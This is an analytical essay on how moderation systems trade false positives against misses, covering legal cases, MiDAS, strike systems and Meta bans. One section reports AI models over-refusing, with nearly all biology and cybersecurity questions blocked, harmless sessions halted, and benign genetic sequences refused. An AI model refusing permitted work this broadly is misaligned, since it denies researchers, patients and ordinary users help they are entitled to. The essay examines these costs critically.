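The best-known statement of a preference for one kind of error over another comes from criminal law. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that "it is better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer." This could mean two different things when applied to moderation.

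A ten-to-one ratio could mean that one false positive is as bad as ten misses. A system with calibrated scores should then act only on posts that score above 10/11, or about 91%. On the example platform (0.5% prevalence and a d′ of 3), this would remove about 7,550 violating posts a day and only about 275 innocent ones. It would also leave up 85% of violations, or roughly 150 misses for each wrong removal.

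Blackstone's ratio could also be a statement about totals, meaning that ten misses for every false positive is acceptable. The same platform would reach that ratio by removing posts that are more than about 60% likely to break the rules. It would catch 34% of violations and wrongly remove about 3,300 posts a day, and the threshold would imply that a false positive is only about 1.5 times as bad as a miss. Anyone who quotes Blackstone when discussing thresholds should say which reading they mean.

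There are two good reasons not to apply either version directly. Blackstone was writing about punishments that included death, while many moderation errors remove only a single post. Acquitting a guilty person also doesn't repeat the crime, whereas a violating post that stays up keeps harming people as long as others can see it. Both points favour a higher cost ratio than Blackstone's.

A third difference favours caution. Police and prosecutors have usually gathered evidence against a defendant before a trial begins, whereas a classifier examines everybody. A small false positive rate can therefore affect far more innocent people than a court system would. At a given threshold, examining everybody changes the number of errors but not how bad each one is. Blackstone's weighting also becomes more appropriate as the penalty grows. Accusing a family of welfare fraud or closing somebody's business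 account on a platform is much closer to punishment than hiding a rude comment.

The public doesn't seem to share Blackstone's preference even for criminal trials. Garrett and Mitchell (2023), in *Error Aversions and Due Process*, surveyed more than 10,000 Americans and found that a majority considered false convictions and false acquittals equally bad. A sizeable minority thought false acquittals were worse. Weighting the two errors equally would mean convicting whenever guilt is more likely than not, but I doubt most respondents would accept a court that convicted people on a 51% probability. People who rate two errors in the abstract may not have thought about the threshold their answer implies, so a survey for a moderation system should also show respondents how many wrong removals and misses would result.

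### Choosing error rates openly

Douek argues that platforms should acknowledge that they choose error rates and should make the choice in public. Her argument begins with volume. In the last quarter of 2020, Facebook took action on more than 105 million pieces of content, not counting spam and fake accounts. Nobody could decide so many cases without making mistakes. The most important decisions also come before any particular post exists, when people design the system and train its classifiers. Those decisions apply to the whole platform, so it makes little sense to evaluate them one speaker at a time.

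Douek argues that since some errors are inevitable, designers should decide which kinds they prefer. She calls this the principle of probability and pairs it with proportionality, which requires a justification for every restriction on speech and a stronger one for a greater restriction. Early in the pandemic, platforms removed false health claims more aggressively, even though they expected to make more errors than usual, because they judged that moderating badly would do less harm than not moderating. Meta made the opposite choice in 2025, when it announced that it would tolerate more missed violations to reduce wrongful removals. Under Douek's approach, the public can legitimately debate both decisions, but it needs the error rates to do so.

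US free speech law has traditionally taken a different approach. Courts can strike down a law that covers too much protected speech, even if it also covers a lot of speech the government can prohibit. Douek quotes the constitutional scholar John Hart Ely's summary of the doctrine, "that false-positives are not to be tolerated." The First Amendment restrains governments, not private companies, but Douek argues that it strongly influenced how the early platforms thought about their own rules.

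The objection behind this tradition also applies outside the United States. Rights belong to individuals, and a person whose account is suspended by mistake isn't helped by 95% of other suspensions being correct. On this view, institutions owe each person a serious attempt at the right decision, however accurate they are on average.

Douek replies that no legal system guarantees an accurate decision. Burdens of proof, court budgets and procedural rules affect who suffers from errors, even when nobody describes them that way. The only ways to avoid probabilistic enforcement would be to restrict speech severely or leave everything up, and she thinks either would serve free expression worse. Breaking up the large platforms wouldn't help, because the same volume of speech would still need moderating somewhere.

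This is a convincing reply to anyone who demands zero errors, but less so to someone who asks only that every person get an explanation and a real chance to contest a serious penalty. Douek largely accepts that more modest demand, since she wants strong procedural protections before a platform removes an entire account. Someone who takes the individual view seriously could still find those protections inadequate and insist on a limit on any innocent person's chance of being penalised, whatever the benefit to others. That would favour a cap on the false positive rate over the expected-cost rule, despite the inefficiencies of caps.

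European copyright law shows how hard it is to turn the individual view into a rule. A 2019 EU directive requires sites that host users' uploads to make their best efforts to keep certain protected works off their services, but those efforts must not prevent people from uploading lawful material, including parody and quotation. Taken literally, the second requirement allows almost no false positives. When Poland challenged the directive, Advocate General Henrik Saugmandsgaard Øe, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, concluded that a negligible number of false positives would not automatically break the rule. He added that error rates should be "as low as possible" and that platforms should not use a filter that produces a significant number of false positives, which still leaves someone to decide what counts as negligible.

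The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law, takes a step towards Douek's position by requiring platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation tools. The law doesn't set an acceptable rate, explain how to calculate one, or distinguish between false positives and misses.

### Why engineers can't leave values out

Philosophers of science have a more general argument, called the argument from inductive risk, that any threshold involves a value judgement. Kaivanto and Steel trace its classic form to Richard Rudner, who pointed out in 1953 that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis has therefore decided that the remaining uncertainty is tolerable, and how much is tolerable depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, Rudner said we should demand stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain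 a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

Heather Douglas later extended the argument to decisions that come before the final conclusion, such as whether to record a tumour as malignant. Labelling plays the same role in moderation. If a company tells its reviewers to mark doubtful posts as violations, the classifier will learn to give such posts high scores, so the company has accepted more false positives before anyone chooses a threshold.

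Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all and should only report how probable they are. Isaac Levi thought that scientists do accept hypotheses, but that only scientific values, such as simplicity and explanatory scope, should guide them. More recently, Gregor Betz argued that scientists can avoid the value judgement by building the uncertainty into their claims.

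Whatever their merits in science, these objections don't help much with enforcement. An engineer could follow Jeffrey by supplying a calibrated score and leaving the threshold to someone else. This is often sensible, because engineers have no special authority to decide how bad a wrongful suspension is. But the post has to stay up or come down, so someone else still has to make that judgement. Levi's scientific values are no help in deciding whether to suspend an account.

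Standard statistical procedures can also conceal the judgement. Scurich, John and Burns, in *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, a report funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, discuss how officials decide which airline passengers get quicker security checks. They warn that the officials' implicit tradeoffs may not be acceptable to everyone affected, and describe setting the tradeoff as "an inherently subjective value judgment." But in their introductory example, which uses invented data, they call a cut-off optimal because it gives the highest sum of recall and the share of negatives correctly cleared.

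That cut-off is best only if the cost ratio equals (1 − π)/π. At a prevalence of 0.5%, using it means counting one miss as equal to 199 false positives. A team that copied this procedure would weight misses very heavily, probably without noticing. Later in the report, Scurich and colleagues include the costs explicitly, which is the better method.

### Reading the cost ratio from an existing threshold

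The calculation also works backwards. If a system acts whenever a calibrated score exceeds p, the people who run it are treating one false positive as equivalent to this many misses:

C_FP / C_FN = p / (1 − p)

| The system acts above | One false positive counts as much as |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 0.01 misses |
| 50% | 1 miss |
| 90% | 9 misses |
| 95% | 19 misses |
| 99% | 99 misses |

A manager who chooses a 99% confidence threshold because it sounds responsible may not realize that the system would let 99 frauds through to avoid one wrongful accusation. That trade-off may be right for a penalty that ruins somebody's livelihood, but it almost certainly isn't for a warning label.

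Herzog did the same with human decisions, using signal detection theory. From published data on 28 emergency physicians in a trauma triage study, he calculated each doctor's "benefits–harms ratio", which compares the benefit of catching a real case with the harm of a false alarm. The middle 90% of the distribution ran from 16 to 45, so patients with the same injuries could meet doctors whose implied values differed almost threefold. The sample is small, and some of the variation may come from doctors' different beliefs about how common serious injuries were. If a doctor believes that serious cases are twice as common as they are, the calculation will overstate her preference for avoiding misses by a factor of two.

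You also can't tell from an implied ratio why somebody chose the threshold. Kaivanto and Steel cite several philosophers who point out that people may pick thresholds out of convenience or inertia. A previous employee may simply have typed in 90%. The ratio is still useful, because the people now responsible can say whether they would defend it. If they wouldn't, they should change the threshold.

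Using published precision in place of p is an easy and serious mistake, because precision is an average and p concerns the marginal case. On the example platform, a precision of 90% corresponds to a threshold of about 74%. One false positive therefore counts as much as 2.8 misses, not the nine that using 90% as p would give.

An outsider who knows the results at two settings can get closer to the marginal figure. At its strict threshold, the stronger classifier in the first section (d′ = 3.6) removed about 31,200 violating posts and 5,000 innocent ones. At the looser threshold, it removed 45,000 violating posts and 99,500 innocent ones. The looser setting adds 13,800 correct removals and 94,500 wrong ones, so only about 13% of the additional removals are correct, even though average precision is 31%. A platform that prefers the looser setting must think that a miss is at least 6.8 times as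 bad as a false positive. Average precision would suggest a minimum of only 2.2. Platforms could make the marginal figure easier to estimate by having reviewers check a sample of items from just above the threshold and publishing the result separately.

### When the law penalises only misses

Users and victims bear most of the harm from both kinds of error, and the platform responds to whatever part reaches it through fines, lost customers and bad publicity. Suppose a miss costs a platform an average of $50 in expected legal penalties and a wrong removal costs it 50 cents in lost goodwill. A miss is then 100 times as expensive for the platform, so it saves money by removing everything with more than a 1% chance of being illegal. If a miss is only 10 times as harmful to the public as a wrong removal, the platform should remove only content with more than a 9.1% chance. A law that penalises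 only misses can therefore produce too many removals even if the platform sets its threshold carefully.

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) became the standard example of a law that penalizes only one kind of error. Large social networks had to remove "manifestly unlawful" content within 24 hours of a complaint and most other illegal content within seven days. Fines could reach €50 million, but the original law had no penalty for removing lawful posts. However, the fines applied to systematic failures, not individual mistakes, which weakened the incentive to delete anything doubtful.

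The evidence on what happened is mixed. In reports for the first half of 2018, YouTube said it had removed or blocked about 27% of the items reported under the law, Facebook about 21% and Twitter about 11%. The platforms clearly weren't deleting everything people complained about. But a low removal rate doesn't show that the removals were correct, because most complaints may have been unfounded.

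The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, later examined deleted comments on Facebook and YouTube in three European countries. It reported in 2024 that about 99% of the deleted comments from German pages were legal. Legal comments can still break a platform's own rules, and users and page owners delete comments too, so this figure does not measure over-removal by platforms. Neither set of figures isolates the effect of the law. The incentive towards over-removal is clear in theory, but the size of its effect in Germany remains uncertain.

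The US Take It Down Act of 2025 is more lopsided. It requires platforms to remove intimate images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission can act against platforms that don't comply, but a platform that removes an image in good faith isn't liable for the removal, even if the image turns out to be lawful. A platform that is unsure about an image therefore has a legal reason to delete it, with almost no legal reason to investigate first.

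That may be the right choice for this type of content. Each additional hour online can do severe and irreversible harm, while few people lose much if a lawful intimate image disappears for a while. But people may also use the procedure against other material, such as news photographs or political satire, where the balance of harms is very different. Platforms have been required to run the removal process only since May 2026, so it is too early to say how often this happens.

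Douek notes that a law can make automated moderation necessary without mentioning it, by setting deadlines that human reviewers couldn't meet. A legislature that sets a 24-hour limit therefore influences which errors platforms make, and it should say how many wrong removals it will accept.

### Misuse classifiers on AI models

AI companies use classifiers to stop people from getting help with weapons or cyberattacks. Almost everyone who asks an AI model about viruses is a student, a patient or someone with an ordinary job in science or medicine. A rare few could use the answer to contribute to a catastrophe. Missing a harmful request can therefore do far more damage than blocking an innocent one, but there are also far more innocent requests that could be blocked by mistake.

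Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that, in the company's tests, the model could give a malicious user significant help unavailable elsewhere. When a classifier detects a restricted request, the system sends it to a less capable model. Anthropic expected many false positives and accepted them because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic." The classifier deliberately blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely harmless.

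The expected-cost rule explains why a company might want such a margin. Suppose that a needless block costs a user $1 in delay and annoyance, that a biological attack would do $100 billion of damage, and that one missed request in a million leads to an attack that wouldn't otherwise have happened. A miss then costs $100,000 on average, so the system should block any request with more than about a 0.001% chance of being harmful. If only one missed request in a billion leads to an attack, a miss costs $100 and the threshold rises to about 1%. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and using the wrong one could put the threshold off by a factor of about a thousand.

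The harm from a false positive is also uncertain. A person with a homework question loses little by getting an answer from a slightly weaker model. Other users lose more. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes reports of harmless requests that stopped sessions mid-task. Researchers may lose the most. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, and said that it sees biology and medicine as the greatest opportunity for AI to do good. Patients may also wait longer for a treatment because of a blocked request, and they would not know that a classifier was involved.

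Anthropic's strongest argument for the broad block is that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Blocking biology questions inconvenienced users much less than that delay would have, because they could use the model for everything else in the meantime. The argument becomes weaker the longer the block lasts.

According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. It also refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. Anthropic may have intended to block some of these requests, so the refusal rates may overstate the false positive rates.

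In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules that its biology classifier learns from and retrained it, which reduced biology-related blocks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* later described the same improvement more narrowly, as 85% fewer blocks on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Neither source gives an absolute rate, so the share of harmless requests blocked could have fallen from 60% to 9%, or from 10% to 1.5%. Anthropic said in the August announcement that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but gave no figure for recall, so part of the change may have come from a looser threshold.

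The latest published figure for cybersecurity comes from the release of Fable 5.1, when Anthropic expected about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. Part of that reduction came from a rule change that allowed people to use the model to find software vulnerabilities, so the number of blocks would have fallen even if the classifier had been no more accurate.

Anthropic has also made its safeguards stricter. It said in *Redeploying Fable 5* that a new cybersecurity classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. It also chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model had become better at cyberattacks, and it says that model's safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5. This is what the expected-cost rule recommends when a miss would do more harm.

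*BioFirewall* (2026) reports paired figures, which company announcements usually lack. It measured how often three Claude models refused to engage with genetic sequences when asked to screen them for hazards. The last column, calculated here from the two rates, shows how well each model's refusals separated the two groups.

| Model | Toxin sequences refused | Benign sequences refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
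| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% | 2.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% | 1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | none |

Sonnet 5 refused slightly more of the dangerous sequences than Opus 4.8, but nearly six times as many of the benign ones. If one sequence in a million were dangerous, relying on Sonnet's refusals instead of Opus's would mean refusing about 4.8 million more benign sequences for each additional dangerous one refused. That might not be justified even if missing a dangerous sequence were far worse than refusing a benign one. According to the paper, a refusal doesn't prove that a model recognised the hazard, so these results describe the models' behaviour and not their skill at screening.

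Anthropic's other response is to use different safeguards for different people. Vetted organisations can apply for Claude Mythos, the same underlying model as Fable with fewer restrictions on work in their field. This fits the cost rule, because a suspicious-looking request is more likely to be innocent if vetting has made harmful requests rarer, and because wrongful blocks do the most harm to professional researchers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for its newest models. The company still decides who qualifies, and if it wrongly rejects a researcher, that one false positive blocks every restricted request they would have made.

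## Matching the threshold to the penalty

A wrongful ban does far more harm than a wrongful warning label, so the expected-cost rule gives each penalty its own threshold. An institution also has to decide which cases a person should check and how a user's separate violations should add up.

### One classifier, several thresholds

A platform that suspects a post breaks its rules can label it, demote it (show it to fewer people), hold it for human review or remove it. It can also suspend the author, close the account or report the author to the police. Stronger actions usually prevent more harm when the suspicion is right and do more harm when it is wrong. The platform should compare each action with the next milder one, because the milder one is still available. The earlier rule for calibrated scores then applies, with C_FP as the extra harm that the stronger action does to an innocent user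 and C_FN as the extra harm that it prevents if the post really is a violation.

The table applies this to the platform with 10 million posts a day, a prevalence of 0.5% and a d′ of 3. The harm figures are invented, with one unit equal to the harm of wrongly removing one post. A violation left alone does 10 units of harm, and suspensions and bans prevent more than that because they also stop later violations. The last two columns count all posts above each threshold.

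| Action | Harm if wrong | Harm prevented if right | Act above | Violating posts a day | Innocent posts a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0.01 | 1 | 1.0% | 44,900 | 417,000 |
| Demote | 0.1 | 5 | 2.2% | 42,100 | 227,000 |
| Remove | 1 | 10 | 15% | 31,000 | 35,300 |
| Suspend for a month | 30 | 15 | 85% | 9,900 | 590 |
| Ban permanently | 500 | 20 | 98.9% | 1,900 | 9 |

The removal threshold is 15% here, compared with 9.1% in the earlier example, where the only alternative was to do nothing. It is higher because demotion already prevents half the harm and hurts an innocent user only a tenth as much as removal does. The ban threshold is so high that fewer than 4% of violating posts lead to a ban, but the platform still wrongly bans about 3,200 people a year.

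Such extreme thresholds are hard to check. Distinguishing a true probability of 98.9% from one of 97% takes many labelled examples near the top of the scale, and at 97% the share of wrong bans among marginal cases is nearly three times as high. This is a good reason not to ban anyone, or report anyone to the police, based on one classifier score alone.

The same logic applies when the detection method changes. In *SoK*, a survey of moderation for encrypted services, Scheffler and Mayer (2023) note that machine learning may identify content with less confidence than matching it against a database of known material. A weaker response may then be appropriate.

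### How staffing sets the width of the review band

A common design uses two thresholds. The system acts automatically above the upper one and does nothing below the lower one, and people review whatever falls between them. The institution sets the upper threshold according to how sure it wants to be before acting without human review. It then sets the lower one according to how many reviewers it has.

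If the platform automatically removes only posts with a violation probability above 90%, it removes about 8,000 violating posts and 320 innocent ones a day. If its staff can review 20,000 more posts, the review band extends down to a probability of about 44%, and about 13,250 of the reviewed posts are violations. Doubling the staff extends the band to about 23%, but staff find only about 6,400 more violations in the second 20,000 posts.

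With the smaller staff, a post with a 40% chance of being a violation stays up only because nobody has time to review it. If a miss is more than 1.5 times as bad as a wrong removal, removing that post without review would do less harm than leaving it up. Demoting it may be better than either. An institution with a review band should therefore decide in advance how to handle posts its reviewers can't get to, especially those left over when violations surge and the band narrows.

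### Human review as a second test

Requiring a reviewer to confirm each flag works like giving a patient a second medical test. Take the stronger classifier from the first section, with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 45,000 violating posts and 99,500 innocent ones a day. Suppose reviewers confirm 90% of the violations and wrongly confirm 5% of the innocent posts. If their errors are independent of the classifier's, the two rates multiply:

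- combined recall = 90% × 90% = 81%
- combined false positive rate = 1% × 5% = 0.05%

Wrong removals fall from 99,500 a day to about 5,000, and precision rises from 31% to 89%. In exchange, the platform misses 4,500 more violations and has to pay for 144,500 reviews a day.

Errors are independent only if the reviewer is no more likely to misjudge an innocent post that the classifier flagged than any other innocent post. That is often untrue, because a sarcastic threat seen without its surrounding conversation can lead both to the same mistake. Reviewers may also defer to the machine, which psychologists call automation bias. If they accept one flag in 10 without review and judge the rest as before, wrong removals nearly triple to about 14,400 a day. If they accept three in 10, wrong removals reach about 33,300 a day and precision falls to 56%.

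An institution can make reviewers less likely to defer to the classifier by hiding its score and mixing in posts it did not flag, so that reviewers can't assume every item is a likely violation. Neither step helps if the reviewer has the same misleading evidence as the classifier.

### MiDAS: fraud findings with little or no review

Michigan's unemployment agency has published unusually detailed figures on decisions made with and without human involvement. From October 2013 to August 2015, it used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to identify benefit fraud and assess penalties. According to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), the state had said the system was designed to run without human intervention, and the state demanded repayment plus penalties of up to four times the original amount.

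The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that people had not appealed. It published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Original decision | Cases | Reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reported that the agency reversed about 44,000 fraud findings in total, or 70%. The often-quoted error rate of 93% comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, covered in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). FOX 17 reported that, according to the Auditor General, judges affirmed only 8% of fraud findings on appeal, although the other 92% included cases that they modified or sent back to the agency.

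The second row comes closest here to measuring human review as a second test. The reversal rate was much lower when an investigator was involved, but 44% is still terrible for a finding of fraud. The comparison doesn't show how much the investigators helped, because the agency may have referred different kinds of cases to them and the figures leave out any accusations they dropped.

The agency's reasons for the reversals suggest that shared evidence contributed more to the 44% than deference to the computer did. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed about half of the cases with staff involvement and reversed 47.5% of them, according to *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72% of those reversals, it had originally averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter, so someone who earned money in January and claimed benefits in March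 could appear to have worked while claiming. A careful investigator who accepted this method would have repeated the computer's mistake. In another 15%, the agency obtained new information by contacting the claimant, which suggests that a phone call before the decision would have prevented some errors.

MiDAS also attached a severe penalty to evidence that supported only a mild one. In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The evidence may have justified asking for the money back, but a fraud penalty also requires intent. The agency upheld about 15% of the computer-only findings, or one for every 5.7 it reversed. Running that part of the system was therefore better than doing nothing only if failing to penalise one fraud was more than 5.7 times as bad as wrongly penalising a claimant. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment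 Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that the penalty led to lost homes and bankruptcies, so that ratio would be hard to defend.

Since August 2015, trained staff have had to review every potential fraud case. *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) describes a settlement in which the agency also agreed to keep delaying collection while an appeal is pending. The delay reduces the harm from a false positive, even if it doesn't make one less likely. The state refunded more than $20.8 million after its review, and a court approved a further $20 million settlement in January 2024.

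### How wrong strikes add up

Many platforms penalise repeated violations through strikes, which lead to heavier penalties as they accumulate. No single error can close an account, but even a tiny false positive rate per post can give a user a high chance of a wrongful strike over a year of posting.

A user who posts 1,000 times a year and never breaks a rule can still receive wrong strikes. If each post has the same small chance of a wrong strike and the errors are independent, the number of wrong strikes per year approximately follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. Its average is the number of posts times the false positive rate.

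| False positive rate | Expected wrong strikes a year | Chance of five or more | Chance of 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.4% | about 1 in 9 million |
| 0.2% | 2 | 5.3% | 0.005% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 56% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 10 | 97% | 54% |

Doubling the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.2% makes five wrong strikes about 14 times as likely. Posting twice as often has the same effect. At a rate of 0.1%, an innocent user who posts 5,000 times a year has a 56% chance of getting five wrong strikes, so a fixed strike limit is much harsher on people who post a lot.

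Errors also tend to fall repeatedly on the same people. Someone who writes about terrorism, or who quotes the abuse they receive, will keep producing posts that resemble violations. Suppose the average false positive rate is 0.1%, but it is 0.55% for a tenth of users and 0.05% for everyone else. The chance of five wrong strikes is then 64% in the first group and 6.4% across all users, compared with 0.4% if everyone had the same false positive rate. A platform that knows only its average error rate could underestimate wrongful bans by a factor of 17.

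Raising the strike limit often prevents many wrongful bans while only briefly delaying deserved ones. Suppose a persistent violator posts 1,000 times a year, 5% of those posts break the rules, and the classifier catches 90% of the violations. They get about 45 strikes a year, so raising the limit from five to 10 delays their ban by about six weeks. For an innocent user who posts as often, with a false positive rate of 0.5% per post, the same change reduces the chance of a ban within a year from 56% to 3.2%. The delay matters more when each violation is dangerous, which is why platforms ban people immediately for the worst ones.

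Meta moved in this direction in 2023. Its earlier policies had quickly imposed month-long blocks, according to Fortune (2023). The article quotes Monika Bickert, Meta's vice president of content policy, acknowledging that some well-intentioned people ended up in "Facebook jail" without knowing whether an enforcement mistake had put them there. Meta's *How We’re Improving Facebook’s Penalty System* (2023) presented the changes as a response to calls for more proportionate penalties.

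Under the scale in Meta's *Restricting accounts*, the first strike on Facebook usually brings a warning, the seventh a one-day ban on posting and the tenth a 30-day ban. But Meta's *Disabling accounts* says Meta can restrict an account for 30 days or remove it after five strikes. The table shows why this difference matters. Actual risks should be lower than those in the table, because Meta doesn't apply a strike for every violation, and it cancels a strike if it finds on appeal that the post followed the rules.

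### Apple's limit of 30 matches

In 2021, Apple planned to detect known images of child sexual abuse in iCloud photo libraries by comparing a digital fingerprint of each photo with fingerprints of known abuse images. It started by deciding that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account had to be below one in a trillion. Apple (2021) tested the software on 100 million photographs that were not abuse images and found three false matches. The company then assumed a much worse rate of one in a million and calculated how many matches to require before flagging an account. It expected to start with a threshold of 30 matches.

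A threshold of 30 matches leaves a very large margin. At one false match per million photos, a person with 100,000 innocent photos has about a 10% chance of at least one false match. If errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more false matches stays below one in a trillion for libraries of up to about 5.7 million photos.

The weak point is again the assumption that errors are independent. The fingerprints were designed to match an image even after cropping or resizing, so if one innocent photo falsely matched, near-identical shots of the same scene might match too. Somebody could also deliberately create innocent-looking images that match. Apple therefore planned further checks. The blog Educated Guesswork describes a second fingerprint check, designed to make different mistakes from the first. Reviewers would then have had to confirm the images before Apple disabled an account or reported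 it to a child safety organisation.

Apple's approach would also have missed every account with fewer than 30 matches, however clear each match was. The company never launched the system. Critics objected mainly on privacy grounds and because governments might demand searches for other material, so the system's failure is little evidence for or against the method of setting the threshold.

A platform could set strike limits in the same way. To keep the annual risk of a ban below one in a million for an innocent user who posts 1,000 times a year, it would need a limit of 10 strikes if the false positive rate were 0.1% and 20 if it were 0.5%. If errors fall mostly on certain users, the platform should use the false positive rate for those users.

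### Meta's account bans in 2026

A strike limit doesn't protect a user whom a platform bans for a single violation. In June 2026, the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, ruled for the first time on a permanent account ban. The case, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), concerned an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers that had twice posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. The Board upheld the ban but raised serious concerns about how Meta decided to impose it.

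Meta had failed to review either threat promptly, and acted only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. The company had restricted the account 10 times for other violations, but only by stopping it from broadcasting live. Meta told the Board that it does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules. The Board doubted that a ban on live broadcasts does much to deter people who break the rules in ordinary posts, and suggested temporarily stopping them from posting.

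The earlier table shows that without suspension as a middle penalty, both kinds of error get worse, even with the same classifier. The best threshold for a ban falls from 98.9% to 98.0%, and wrongful bans rise from about 9 to 25 a day. About 7,000 violating posts a day that would have led to a suspension now lead only to removal.

The Board received more than 750 eligible public comments, largely from users who didn't understand why they had lost their accounts or thought the reason was wrong. Many said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation content. People with a grievance are more likely to comment, so the comments can't show what share of bans are wrong. But many of the complaints seem to concern immediate bans, where one error is enough to remove an account.

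Some users also said Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. The Board said that an appeal isn't effective if it repeats the same automated process with the same inputs. In the earlier arithmetic, the second test's errors are then perfectly correlated with the first's, so it corrects none of them. The Board asked platforms to let users explain themselves in writing and to prioritise human review in edge cases. Because the case was a pilot, these were general principles and not formal recommendations to Meta. Some European users can also appeal a suspension to an outside body such as Appeals Centre Europe.

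The Board has not yet decided another case, which it announced on 2 December 2026 in *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case*. A human reviewer found that an Instagram profile picture showing Romanian fascist leaders broke Meta's rules, and Meta disabled the account. The account had posted nothing else, although its name also contained a racial slur. Meta says it would have removed the picture if it had been an ordinary post, but that a profile picture also indicates what an account is for. The Board will therefore have to consider when one piece of evidence, even if reviewed by a person, is enough for a ban.

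Another reported wrongful ban came on 17 October 2026, when Instagram took down the account of No Kings, a US protest movement, during a day of nationwide demonstrations. Legum (2026) reports in *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* that the account was offline for about 90 minutes and could not post for more than three and a half hours in total. Meta apologised and said that very frequent posting had triggered an automated system. It later said instead that an AI tool had been reading profiles and posts in intense bursts. Under either explanation, the system took severe action because of unusual activity, when a protest group would be expected to be unusually active.

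In a statement three days later, the Oversight Board (2026) said Meta's mistake-prevention systems should have caught the error. It also asked why No Kings was not in cross-check, a programme that ensures human review before Meta acts against certain important accounts. Extra review makes sense where a mistake would do unusual harm, but cross-check protects only people Meta has already recognised as important, and a small business that depends on Instagram may have just as much to lose.

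*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes one such business, run by a couple who teach English to nearly a million followers. Meta flagged their accounts for fraud and rejected their appeal a week later. In another case, hackers seized a community organiser's accounts, and Meta then deleted the accounts over alleged child exploitation material. In a case like that, a classifier could be right about the content and still get an innocent person punished, so testing it on posts alone would not reveal the error.

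One ban can also spread to other accounts. Stroebele Romero (2026), in *Metas Willkür unterworfen*, reports that a journalist in Berlin lost the Instagram accounts of a podcast and an equipment rental service because Meta had disabled the Facebook account linked to them. If the first ban was wrong, so were the other two, and counting all three as independent findings would overstate the evidence against him.

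Meta says its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations, and that older tools were responsible for the five bans the New York Times asked about. Those figures are encouraging, but they don't show how often Meta wrongly bans people. Bans are probably a small share of enforcement decisions, so total mistakes could fall by 13% while wrongful bans increased.

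## Measuring false positives and misses in a running system

In late 2024, Meta took action on 66.6 million pieces of content for adult nudity and sexual activity, roughly twice as many as in the previous quarter. Users may have posted more of it, Meta may have become better at finding it, or its systems may have started removing more posts that broke no rules. Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* uses this example to show that outsiders can't tell from a count of removals which explanation is right. Successful appeals reveal some wrongful removals, but many people who wrongly lose a post never appeal. To learn its error rates, a platform needs people to check a random sample of its decisions, including decisions to leave posts alone.

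### Estimating precision from a sample of removals

Precision is the easier of the two rates to estimate. The platform picks removals at random and asks trained labellers to judge each one against the rule, preferably without telling them that the system removed it. The share they judge to be violations is the estimated precision.

Suppose labellers check 1,000 removals and agree with 900 of them. The estimated precision is 90%, and its standard error (the typical distance between such an estimate and the true value) is

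√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) = 0.95 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from 88.1% to 91.9%. If the platform removes 100,000 posts a day, between 8,100 and 11,900 of those removals are probably wrong. The width of the interval depends on the number of labels and hardly at all on the size of the platform. Halving the width takes four times as many labels.

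Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, argue that an exact estimate is unnecessary when precision is close to 100%, because the system is then working well. That is reasonable for removals of single posts but not for permanent bans. If labellers find 10 mistakes among 1,000 bans, the true share of wrong bans could be from about 0.5% to 1.8%. If they check 300 bans and find no mistakes, up to 1% of bans could still be wrong.

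Judging the sampled items is harder than doing the statistics. Many false positives are borderline cases, and Wei and colleagues note that deciding whether a post was illegal may take a lawyer or a court ruling.

### Why recall takes so many more labels

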